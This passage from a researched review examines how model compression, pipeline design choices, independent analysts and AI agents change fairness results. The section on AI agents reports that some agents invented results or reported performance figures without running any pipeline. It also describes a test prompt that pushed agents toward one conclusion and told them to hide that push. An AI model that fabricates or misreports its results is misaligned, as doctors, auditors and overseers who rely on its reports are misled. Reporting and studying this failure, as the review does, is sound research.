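| Male | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% |
| Not male | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| Young | 2.6% → 2.7% | 21.4% → 28.6% |
| Not young | 3.2% → 4.3% | 24.5% → 33.1% |

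Pruning made both kinds of error more common in all four groups. It widened the gaps in both error rates between the age groups but slightly narrowed those between men and others. Hooker and colleagues link the unequal effects to rare combinations in the training data, where blond men make up 0.85% of the photos and other blond people 14%. Rarity may explain why the model misses so many blond men, but its false positives among men are errors on men who aren't blond, and such men are not rare.

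The same paper found much smaller effects from quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed the usual prediction for about 400 photos, compared with about 5,000 after 95% pruning. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks with up to 90% of their weights removed may show no added bias if developers prune and retrain them suitably.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain mathematically why some groups are more vulnerable. If pruning changes the weights by a total distance d, the increase in group a's average loss is at most about

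G_a × d + ½ × C_a × d².

G_a measures how steeply the group's loss changes when the weights change, and C_a measures how sharply the loss curves. Training stops when small changes to the weights no longer reduce the overall loss. At that point the groups' total effects on the weights cancel out, so if one of two groups has nine times as many records as the other, the smaller group's G must be nine times as large. C_a tends to be high when many of the group's members have predictions near the threshold, where rounding also changes decisions most easily.

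The formula gives only an upper limit, so a group with a higher limit does not necessarily lose more accuracy. But the results fit the theory in an experiment on classifying faces by ethnicity. Under heavy pruning, accuracy held up for white people, who made up 42% of the data, but dropped sharply for the smallest group, which made up 7%.

Tran and colleagues also retrained pruned networks to make the groups' losses more equal. In one test with 90% of the weights removed, this reduced the largest accuracy gap between age groups from 13.4 to 5.0 points. Overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 47.2%. Without the correction, the gap was larger at 30% pruning (17.9 points) than at 90%, so heavier pruning does not always widen gaps.

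### Quantized language models

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten language models with five quantized versions of each. Overall bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases with 8-bit weights and in 9% to 13% with 4-bit weights. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

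The overall scores also hid opposite changes for different groups. In quantized versions of one 14-billion-weight model, biased answers became 10.3% less common for short people and 7% more common for men. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) concludes that quantization tends to make generated answers slightly less fair. Its results for income predictions are less consistent. The original LLaMA 3.1 model had a demographic parity difference of 6.1 points between men and women. One quantization method reduced it to 0.2 points with 4-bit weights but increased it to 13.8 with 8-bit weights. Of the seven quantized versions, three had a significantly smaller gap than the original and two had a significantly larger one. The test had only 200 prompts, so if half described women, one changed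 answer would move the gap by one point.

Earlier findings conflict similarly. According to *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), some studies found that compression consistently increased errors for under-represented groups, while others found that moderate quantization improved fairness. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons of pruning and quantization in language models, both of which found pruning riskier.

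In speech recognition, *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) examines a third technique, distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. For one pair of models, distillation narrowed the gap between accents but widened the gap between ethnic groups. The paper recommends that auditors test at least one version with fewer than 8 bits and one pruned version, because an audit at the usual 16 bits can miss changes that appear after deployment.

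## Evaluating 61,440 pipelines for one prediction task

Zhang and Chu's protocol runs one model under a list of numerical settings and reports the lowest and highest fairness result. A multiverse analysis does the same with every combination of choices in the whole pipeline. This can reveal effects that experiments that vary one choice at a time miss, because the effect of one choice may depend on another. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) ran 61,440 pipelines that predict who has public health insurance, then scored each resulting model in 28 ways.

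### A method from psychology

Psychologists developed the method after many published findings failed to replicate. A psychologist who tests whether two things are related has to decide which participants to exclude, how to group their ages and how to score a questionnaire. Trying several versions and publishing only the one with a significant result is called p-hacking. But even a researcher who makes each choice once, in good faith, reports only one of the many results the data could have given. Teams that analyze the same data independently reach different answers.

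In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed repeating a study's analysis on every dataset that plausible processing choices would produce. For example, three rules for excluding participants, two ways to group ages and four ways to score a questionnaire produce 24 datasets. If 23 of them show the effect, it hardly depends on these choices. If only four do, readers can check which options those four share.

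Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a closely related method, the specification curve, which sorts the results from smallest to largest and plots them as a curve. Marks underneath show which options produced each result, so readers can see if, for example, all the large effects come from one way of scoring a questionnaire. In *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, Simson (2026) notes that very large sets of results are hard to represent in such plots.

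*What If?*, a short paper by Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), proposed using a multiverse analysis to study fairness. Its method replaced the significance test with a fairness measure and added a step that estimates which choices cause the variation.

### Nine choices and their combinations

The prediction task comes from Folktables, the census datasets that Ding and colleagues released. The model predicts whether people under 65 with an income below $30,000 have public health insurance, such as Medicaid. An agency might use such predictions to decide who should get information about coverage. If the model wrongly predicts that someone is covered, that person would not get this information.

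The analysis has five steps:

1. List the choices in the pipeline, including those that developers usually make without thinking.
2. Fix the options for each choice.
3. Train and test a model for every combination of options.
4. Record each model's performance and fairness.
5. Calculate how much of the variation in fairness each choice, and each combination of choices, explains.

The last column of the table shows how the number of pipelines grows as each choice multiplies the total.

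| Choice | Options | Pipelines so far |
|---|---|---|
| Columns left out | None; race; sex; both | 4 |
| Racial groups dropped from training | None; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" | 20 |
| Numeric columns | Original scale; common scale | 40 |
| Age | As recorded; ten-year bands; three or four equal-sized groups | 160 |
| Income | As recorded; $10,000 bands; three or four equal-sized groups | 640 |
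| Encoding of ordered categories | One-hot; ordinal | 1,280 |
| Model | Logistic regression; elastic net (a regularized regression); random forest; boosted trees | 5,120 |
| Stratification of the data split | None; by insurance status; by race; by both | 20,480 |
| Cutoff for "covered" | Score of 0.5; all but the lowest 10% of scores; all but the lowest 25% | 61,440 |

Stratifying a split gives the training and test data the same proportions of some characteristic. For example, if the split is stratified by race, Black people make up the same share of both sets.

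A tenth choice with four options would have raised the total to 245,760, so researchers have to judge which choices to include. A faster search, like those used to tune hyperparameters, would not solve this problem. It concentrates on promising combinations, so its results are not a representative sample for estimating how much each choice matters.

### How far the gap moved

In the first study, Simson and colleagues tested every pipeline the same way, on the full test set and with nine racial groups kept separate. They measured fairness by the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap in true positive rate or false positive rate between any two groups.

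The pipelines' fairness results covered the entire scale, from 0 to 1. Performance also varied, with accuracy ranging from 41.9% to 72.2% and the F1 score from 0 to 0.598. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1.

Performance predicted fairness poorly. The fairness measure had a correlation of 0.149 with F1 and 0.192 with accuracy, so a linear relationship would explain only about 2% and 4% of the variation in fairness, respectively. Most pipelines had fairly similar F1 scores but very different fairness gaps, so a developer who chose among them by F1 would have had little control over the size of the gap.

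### Splitting the variance between choices

To find out which choices mattered, the team used functional analysis of variance (FANOVA). A small invented example shows how it works. Two ways of splitting the data and two cutoffs give four pipelines with these gaps:

| | Cutoff 1 | Cutoff 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Split 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

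The variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean of 0.50:

(0.10² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.50²) / 4 = 0.09.

The averages for the two splits are 0.20 below and above the mean, so the split contributes 0.20² = 0.04 to the variance. The averages for the cutoffs are 0.10 from the mean, so the cutoff contributes 0.10² = 0.01.

If the two effects added up, split 1 with cutoff 1 would have a gap of 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20, but its actual gap is 0.40. The gap in each of the four pipelines is 0.20 above or below such a sum, and this interaction adds another 0.04 to the variance. The split therefore explains 44% of the variance, the cutoff 11% and their interaction 44%. Which cutoff is fairer depends on the split, because cutoff 2 halves the gap with split 1 and more than doubles it with split 2.

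Nine choices have 2⁹ − 1 = 511 such effects, counting every possible combination. In the insurance study, three of them dominated:

| Choice or combination | Share of the variance in fairness |
|---|---|
| Stratification of the data split | 37.5% |
| Stratification and cutoff together | 31.3% |
| Cutoff | 8.1% |
| Next largest (stratification, cutoff, model and columns left out together) | 0.8% |

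The interaction was strong enough to reverse the ranking of the cutoffs. Labeling all but the lowest 10% of scores as covered gave the least fair models when the split was stratified by insurance status, but the fairest models on average with any other kind of split.

An effect that accounts for a small share of the variance can still be noticeable when the total variation is large. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.3, an effect with a 0.8% share would have a standard deviation of √0.008 × 0.3 ≈ 0.027, or almost 3 percentage points. This is more than half of the 5-point tolerance in the lender example.

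The software calculates the shares from a statistical model fitted to the results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the shares can be wrong if that model fits badly. It also criticizes a simpler method, a regression on the individual choices, for assuming that their effects add up. In the insurance study, such a regression would have missed the second-largest effect.

A small sample of the pipelines would have been enough to identify the most important choices, but not to rank the minor ones reliably. The team repeatedly drew random samples of 1% of the results, about 614 pipelines, and recalculated the shares. The new shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full analysis, a figure that mainly reflects the few large effects. When the team compared only the rank order of the effects, the correlation was 0.529 with a 1% sample and 0.937 with a 20% sample.

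### Scoring one model in 28 ways

The second study left the 61,440 models unchanged and varied only how the researchers evaluated them. They could compare the racial groups separately or compare white people with everyone else, and could keep or remove the groups that the pipeline had dropped from training. They could also use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or US citizens only. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model, or 1,720,320 scores.

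For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores across evaluations were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores ranged from 0, a perfect result, to 1, the worst possible. Of two models examined more closely, one scored 0.638 and the other 1.000 under the evaluation from the first study, but each scored 0 under at least one other evaluation.

Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such differences "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking. A company could leave a discriminatory model as it is and search for an evaluation that makes it look fair.

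Merging groups can easily hide differences between them. Suppose a model correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 covered white people, 150 of 200 covered Asian people and 90 of 200 covered Black people. The true positive rates are 60%, 75% and 45%, so the largest gap is 30 points. An auditor who merges the two smaller groups gets 240 of 400, which is also 60%, and reports no gap. Across the 61,440 models, merging groups consistently tended to hide such differences.

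### About three people in the test set

The size of the reported spread is less reliable than the general finding, because one of the nine groups, Alaska Native people, makes up only about 0.01% of the records. The fairness measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, so a handful of people can determine the score of a model tested on tens of thousands.

Simson and colleagues do not report how many test records each group has, so the counts here are estimates. The Los Angeles and San Francisco subsets suggest that the data come from California. Ding and colleagues report 1,138,289 records nationwide for the insurance task. If California supplies 11.8% of them, as it does in their income task, it has about 134,000. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) provides a check on the order of magnitude, since it counts 380,091 people in the entire California sample. Even without the limits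 on age and income, 0.01% of that sample would be only 38 people.

The table combines this estimate with the group shares in Simson's dissertation. It assumes that a quarter of the records are test data and that 30% of each group have public insurance, roughly the national figure. The last column shows how much the true positive rate would change if the model's prediction changed for one covered person.

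| Group | Share of records | Test records | Covered people among them | Effect of one person (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.7% | 19,000 | 5,700 | 0.02 |
| Black | 5.8% | 1,900 | 580 | 0.2 |
| American Indian | 0.9% | 300 | 90 | 1.1 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.4% | 130 | 40 | 2.5 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, combined census category | 0.3% | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
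| Alaska Native | 0.01% | 3 | 1 | 100 |

A model that finds half of the covered people in every group treats all groups alike in the long run. But it either finds or misses the one covered Alaska Native person in the test set, so that group's true positive rate is 1 or 0. Either way, the gap to the other groups is 0.5, and the model cannot score near 0 however fair it is. With only three Alaska Native people in the test set, there is also about a one-in-three chance that none of them is covered. The group's true positive rate is then undefined, and the score depends on how the software handles undefined values.

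The same arithmetic could explain why the ranking of the cutoffs reversed. If the model labels 90% of people as covered, it might have a true positive rate of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 0.87 in the larger groups. If all three Alaska Native people are among the 90%, both rates for their group are 1, and the larger of the two gaps with the other groups is 0.13. If the one covered person among the three is instead in the lowest-scoring 10%, the group's true positive rate is 0 and the gap is 0.96. One person's score could therefore make the same cutoff look very fair in one test set and very unfair in another.

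The surprising importance of stratification fits this explanation too. In a dataset of this size, stratifying changes which individuals are in the test data but barely changes its overall make-up, so it should have little effect on rates in the large groups. If all pipelines with the same kind of stratification used the same split, as seems likely, then each set of 15,360 models was tested on the same few Alaska Native people. Stratification's 37.5% share may then largely reflect chance differences between four test sets. The team did not test this explanation. Part of the effect could be real, because stratifying by race also fixes the number of people from each group in the test set.

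This problem is worse in the second study because a subset such as San Francisco leaves even fewer people in each small group. In a subset with a tenth of the records, the estimate for American Indian people falls from 90 covered people to nine. If two groups have one covered person each and the model finds half of all covered people, it has a 50% chance of finding only one of the two, which gives the maximum score of 1.

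Perfect scores probably have a similar cause. A score of 0 requires identical true positive rates and identical false positive rates, which almost never happens between two large groups but happens easily if the model makes the same prediction for everyone in a small subset.

One solution is to merge the smallest groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses the same insurance task with California data and combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people into an "Other" group. By the shares in the table, this group makes up about 1.6% of the records. That would be around 540 test records, including about 160 covered people, enough to measure the true positive rate with a standard error of about 4 points. Merging makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide a difference between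 the merged groups, as in the example with Asian and Black people.

### What five new seeds can answer

The team repeated the entire first study five times with different random seeds. The range of fairness scores and the importance of the design choices were very similar each time, so the wide range did not come from one unlucky seed.

But the repeats cannot rule out the small-group explanation, because every new split puts only a few Alaska Native people in the test set. The importance shares also don't show which option of a design choice widens the gaps. Stratifying by insurance status might give the largest gaps in one repeat, and stratifying by race might in the next. Stratification would have a large share both times, but a developer could not learn from this how to split the data. The close match between the repeats doesn't resolve either problem, because it is a correlation over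 511 effects, nearly all close to zero, and stays high as long as the same few effects are the largest.

A more informative test would add the seed to the same analysis as a tenth choice, with several seeds. If one kind of stratification really led to larger gaps, it would do so with most seeds, and stratification would keep its large share. If the effect were due to chance, most of that share would move to the seed and its interaction with stratification. Recalculating the scores without the smallest group would take less computation, since it needs no new models.

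### Weak models and default settings

The range of fairness scores also includes pipelines that nobody would use. For example, a model that labels everyone as not covered has an F1 score of 0 but a perfect equalized odds difference of 0.

Social scientists have had a similar dispute. According to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), Ganslmeier and Vlandas published a multiverse analysis with 3.6 billion combinations in 2025, and Auspurg objected that it overstated the uncertainty because most of the combinations were inferior to others. However many options an analysis includes, a wide range of results is informative only if those options are reasonable.

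On a companion web page, Simson and colleagues strongly advise against some of the options in their analysis, such as dropping racial groups. They included these options to draw attention to the harm. One option removes over a quarter of the training data, including all Asian and Black people. The multiverse therefore covers choices that developers might make, including some they could not defend.

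Restricting the analysis to models with nearly the best F1 score would exclude the useless ones, but it would probably not remove most of the variation, because the team found a wide range of fairness gaps among models with similar F1 scores. That finding is closer to the usual idea of model multiplicity than the headline range from 0 to 1 is, though the small-group problem affects these scores too.

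Simson and colleagues used default hyperparameters for all four types of model because other researchers had already studied tuning. In Schelter's experiments, tuning often reduced the variation in fairness, so fairness may vary less between well-tuned pipelines. Tuning could also change how much the type of model matters. Among the ten largest effects in this study, model type appeared only in combination with other choices.

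The available columns predict insurance status only weakly. In Ding's national data, boosted trees were correct for 78.5% of people, while predicting the more common answer for everyone was correct for 70.2%. The best of the 61,440 pipelines reached 72.2%, but its data probably cover only California, so the figures are not directly comparable. With such weak predictors, many people are likely to score near a cutoff and get unstable predictions.

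### Asking the public which options to allow

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by Using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the general public what belongs on the list of options, since that list can affect the result. They recruited participants through a music-themed citizen science website. The full paper, reprinted in Simson's dissertation, analyzes 534 sessions in which people answered at least some of the questions.

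Participants made up to eight choices for the same insurance task, four about the model and four about its evaluation. One choice was which of the nine racial groups to include in the training data. There are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible selections, and about half of the participants made the same one. The second most common selection was white people only, so a popular choice is not necessarily defensible. The most popular pipeline kept all groups and all columns, left income as recorded and used the more complex of two models. Participants split almost evenly when choosing between two definitions of fairness.

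The researchers also ran all 16,352 possible models and scored each with 48 evaluations. The fairness scores again ranged from 0 to 1, but they were less spread out when the researchers fixed the evaluation to the method participants preferred, which keeps all groups separate and uses the full test data. The most popular model was close to the Pareto front, so few alternatives could improve fairness without reducing performance.

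Public participation suits some design choices better than others. The public can legitimately say whether a model should use race, or whether leaving out a minority is acceptable. The researchers suggest that participants could veto options and leave developers to choose among the rest. But a vote cannot make a measurement more precise, and the preferred evaluation is also the one most affected by the roughly three Alaska Native people in the test set. The team acknowledges in a footnote that taking the largest gap between many groups can overestimate the differences.

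The participants were also volunteers, mostly from Western countries, and few were likely to be affected by an American insurance program. On some questions, a sizable share of them ticked no option or preferred not to answer.

### A multiverse of uncertain predictions

Few machine learning researchers have adopted the method so far. Simson's software package for running such analyses, *multiversum*, lists the study of public input and the FairGround comparison of fairness methods as examples. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) used it in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* to study how certain a model's predictions are for different groups.

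Conformal prediction lets a model give more than one answer when it is unsure. After training the model, the developer uses separate calibration data to check what probability it gives the true answer. Suppose that for 90% of the people in the calibration data, this probability was at least 30%. For each new person, the method then returns every answer with a probability of 30% or more. Someone the model gives an 80% chance of finding work within a year gets one answer, "within a year". Someone it gives a 60% chance gets both answers. If new people resemble those in the calibration data, the true answer is among those returned about 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for the population as a whole and can fail for individual groups.

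The team applied this to German records of people who had just become unemployed. The models predicted who would remain unemployed for more than a year. Six choices produced 900 pipelines:

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data (1,000, 5,000 or 25,000 records) | 3 |
| Years covered by the training data | 3 |
| Columns left out (none, nationality, sex, both, or age) | 5 |
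| Whether to drop non-German people from training | 2 |
| Whether to put numeric columns on a common scale | 2 |
| Type of model | 5 |

All the models were tested on 89,710 spells of unemployment from 2016. The way the data was split was not one of the design choices, which avoids one weakness of the insurance study.

The average number of answers per person ranged from 1.11 to 1.33, so between 11% and 33% of people got both answers, depending on the pipeline. An employment office that sent every such case to a caseworker could have three times as many to review with one pipeline as with another. Model type explained 31% of the variance in the average number of answers, scaling 19%, the amount of training data 18%, and the interaction between model type and scaling 17%. Five repeats with new seeds gave similar shares. These shares describe uncertainty across all people, so they do not show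 which choices matter most for the gap between groups.

The table shows how often the answers included the true one, taking the median over the 900 pipelines.

| Group | True answer included (target: 90%) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-German people | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

Women and non-German people were each slightly above the target as a whole. Non-German women were below it, which was visible only when sex and nationality were combined. The results for non-German men and women also varied much more between pipelines than the overall results did. Sampling error may account for part of the shortfall. If the test data included 2,000 non-German women, for example, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, half the shortfall.

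Random forests and boosted trees gave fewer double answers than the linear models, but for non-German women their answers included the true one less often. An office that chose a pipeline to reduce its caseworkers' workload could therefore make more mistakes about these women, and no caseworker would check these cases because the model would give a single answer.

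## Human analysts and AI agents given the same data

A multiverse analysis covers only the options its researchers think to list. Researchers can instead give the same data and question to many people, or to many AI agents, and let each choose freely. In most such studies, the analysts test a hypothesis rather than train a model for making decisions, but they face many of the same choices, such as which records to keep and which columns to use.

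### Twenty-nine teams and one question about referees

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards (ejections) to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The task is close to a fairness audit of human decisions. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees who had officiated their games over their careers. Two people rated the players' skin tone from photos. Most of the 61 analysts had a doctorate, and the teams commented on each other's methods before submitting final results.

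The results are odds ratios. The odds of a red card are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, so a ratio of 1.31 means the odds are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significantly higher risk for dark-skinned players, and nine found no significant relationship. The table shows four of the analyses.

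| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson regression | 0.89 | 0.49 to 1.60 | No |
| Linear probability model | 1.28 | 0.77 to 2.13 | No |
| Logistic regression | 1.28 | 1.04 to 1.57 | Yes |
| Poisson regression | 2.93 | 0.11 to 78.66 | No |

The teams agreed more closely than the range of estimates and the count of verdicts suggest. The highest estimate came from the least precise analysis, and 15 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39. Two teams estimated the same ratio, 1.28, but reached opposite verdicts. One used a linear model and the other a logistic model, and they controlled for different variables. The linear model's interval was much wider.

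### What explained the differences

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Apart from the number of games, which every team used, only the player's position appeared in more than half of the analyses. One team noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain some of the nonsignificant results. The club and league columns recorded where a player was when the data were collected, which was often not where he had received the card. The organizers let the ten teams that had used these columns reconsider. The type of model also made some difference. The median odds ratio was 1.21 for linear models and 1.34 for logistic ones.

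Silberzahn and colleagues found little sign that differences in skill or initial beliefs caused the spread in the teams' estimates. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. Methods that other analysts rated highly produced a median ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. The correlation between a team leader's initial belief and the team's estimate was 0.14, but its 95% interval ran from −0.25 to 0.49, so 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

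Part of the disagreement may come from the vagueness of the question. *One data set, many analysts* objects that the organizers did not say which players were of interest or whether to adjust for league and position. A team that adjusts for position asks whether a dark-skinned defender gets more red cards than a light-skinned defender. A team that doesn't adjust also counts any difference caused by dark-skinned players playing more often in positions that attract red cards. Both answers can be correct, just as a model can pass one fairness measure and fail another.

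Letting analysts choose freely also makes it hard to tell which decision changed the result. In Simson's insurance study, every option appeared with every other, so the researchers could separate the effect of each. When 29 teams use 21 sets of control variables and many types of model, hardly any two analyses differ in only one respect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites an extreme case, a 2022 study of immigration and social policy in which the researchers could not explain 95.2% of the variation in results.

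### Almost 5,000 analyses by AI agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and decides what to do next. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B from Alibaba. They worked on three tasks: the soccer question, a randomized trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys that ask about television news and political views. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, which removed some of the vagueness of the original soccer study.

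They also gave each agent one of five versions of the instructions, called personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one as true. A fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence in favor. The fifth pushed harder for the same result and told the agent not to mention this in its report.

In pilot runs, some agents had invented results or repeated published findings from memory, so another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited every run. It read the full record of the agent's work and checked, for example, whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, respected the study design and actually produced the numbers it reported. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage that failed.

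| Model | Neutral | Skeptical | Convinced | Seeks support | Seeks support strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 21 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19 | 13 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 31 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 23 | 21 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor, which was also Sonnet, rejected few of Sonnet's analyses under the first three personas. Sonnet may have done better work, or the auditor may have been lenient towards reasoning like its own, and the study cannot distinguish these explanations. But the auditor rejected almost half of Sonnet's runs when the instructions pushed for a particular result, so it was not uniformly lenient.

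The analyses that passed still produced different results. In the television task, the estimated effect ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables, the type of regression and how the agent combined survey years. In the same task, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most insistent persona than under the skeptical one. In the programming task, it was 66 points higher. Discarding failed runs narrowed this difference but did not remove it. Merely describing the hypothesis as true or false had a modest effect.

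Instructions do not account for all of the spread, because p-values in the television task varied widely under every persona. Specifying more of the method reduced the spread. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents one human team's documented method for the soccer data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, although they were free to deviate from the method.

### Agents that build a skin cancer classifier

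A developer can also have a machine learning engineering agent write the whole pipeline, measure its performance on held-out data and try to improve it. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two such agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, on the single task of recognizing malignant skin lesions in photos.

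The agents received over 17,000 training photos labeled by skin tone. The researchers tested the finished pipelines on 656 photos from another collection, balanced between light and dark skin. They measured quality by AUC, as in Tan's skin datasets, and fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among skin-tone groups. They compared the agents with a panel of three dermatologists and with three pipelines written by experts.

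Each of the two agents ran seven times with each of four instructions, for 56 runs in all. The basic instruction was a dermatologist's plain request for a model. The second added a request to be fair across skin tones. The third also asked for a minimal AUC gap between light and dark skin, and the fourth added suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight in training.

The expert solutions beat the agents' pipelines on both quality and fairness. Every agent pipeline scored at least 10 points below the dermatologists in AUC. AIDE did better than MLZero on both measures and used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AIDE used about 6 million, compared with MLZero's 86 million.

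Asking for fairness changed the code more than the outcome. The table shows what the agents did with each instruction.

| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Never used the skin-tone column | About half of the pipelines used skin tone as an input; none tried to improve fairness |
| Be fair | Never used the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted the diagnoses, regardless of skin tone |
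| Minimize the AUC gap | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | Much the same, but two pipelines reported AUC by group |
| Suggested methods | All 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reweighted skin-tone groups |

Even when the agents reweighted the groups, AUC for the darkest skin was often close to that of random guessing. Reweighting gives a group's photos more weight in training, but it doesn't help if the model has not learned to recognize the disease in those photos.

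Richter and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. By the formula for comparing seeds, an experiment with seven runs per instruction can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the fairness instructions. The test set adds uncertainty. If two skin-tone groups each had 200 photos, a quarter of them malignant, and an AUC near 0.65, the gap between their AUCs would have a standard error of about 7 points. Comparisons between pipelines are more precise than that because all pipelines were tested on the same photos.

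The agents' results also varied much more than the experts' did. But each expert baseline is one fixed pipeline, while an agent writes a new pipeline in every run, so the comparison does not show whether seven human experts working separately would have agreed more closely than the agents did.

The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, and current models may do better. Because of a software bug, some AIDE runs reported invented performance figures without having run any pipeline successfully. Such a report would mislead a doctor regardless of the agents' average quality. The researchers had to fix the software before they could test it.

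### Whether agents widen or narrow the spread

Agents could widen the spread because they make new choices on each run. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two agents can reach different conclusions about the same task from the same data. In the one task and dataset it tested, some of the variation came from how the code sorted records with the same date, which affected which record counted as the first. Few researchers would think to list that as a design choice. A developer who accepts an agent's first pipeline sees only one of the results the agent could have produced.

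Agents could also narrow the spread if many developers use the same model and it tends to make the same choices. In the melanoma study, for example, AIDE didn't examine skin tone in any of the 14 pipelines it built from the first two instructions, even though the pipelines' results differed.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a more serious shared habit when they asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk, for example to help child welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. Past investigations brought families services that may have prevented harm, so the records make some children look safer than they would have been without help. A model trained on all the records could advise against investigating the cases where an investigation helps. Under certain assumptions, a developer can avoid this by training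 only on cases that nobody investigated.

Without a hint, none of the responses from the first six models handled this problem in the child welfare or healthcare tasks, so a hundred runs of one of these models would all have taken the wrong approach. Five newer models handled it in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the instructions described how past decisions affect outcomes, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code. The study did not test human developers, who may well make the same mistake, so it shows that the models tend to miss the same problem but not that agents have made pipelines more alike.

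A model's habits can spread only if people also accept them. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had randomly assigned preferences, such as which outcome measure and target population to use. The experts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices.

Suppose half of all developers would drop loan records with a blank income and half would fill in the blanks. If ten lenders decide independently, the chance that all ten make the same choice is 0.2%. If all ten use an agent that fills in the blanks in 90% of runs, the chance is 35%. A self-employed taxi driver who does badly under that choice then has fewer other lenders to try, which is what worries Creel and Hellman.

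Both effects can occur at once, because agents can vary in details while sharing larger assumptions. None of these studies compared the gaps between groups in pipelines that developers built with and without agents, so the agents' net effect on fairness is unknown.

### Whether agent runs are a fair sample

Balaji and colleagues describe a method by Miao and colleagues (2026) that treats the choices agents record as a sample of the possible analyses. But how often agents make a choice depends on the model and its instructions as well as on how reasonable the choice is. Suppose filling in missing values with the median gives a 4-point gap between groups, and using a placeholder gives an 8-point gap. If an agent uses the median in 90% of runs and the placeholder in the rest, the average gap is 4.4 points. A multiverse analysis that counts both options equally would give 6 points. Both options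 are defensible, so neither average is the correct one.

Having another language model audit the runs removes some bad ones but cannot make the rest representative. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that agents may share blind spots from their training data and that nobody knows how much their choices overlap with human analysts' choices. Researchers could test this overlap on the 100 social science studies in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), where at least five people independently reanalyzed one claim from each study.

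Agent runs are better for finding options than for weighting them. According to Balaji and colleagues, about a third of 1,120 choices that Bertran's team recovered from agents' analyses did not fit the team's prepared list of categories. Balaji's team built software that extracts such choices directly from the code, including ones that the agent leaves out of its report. A person then judges which are acceptable.

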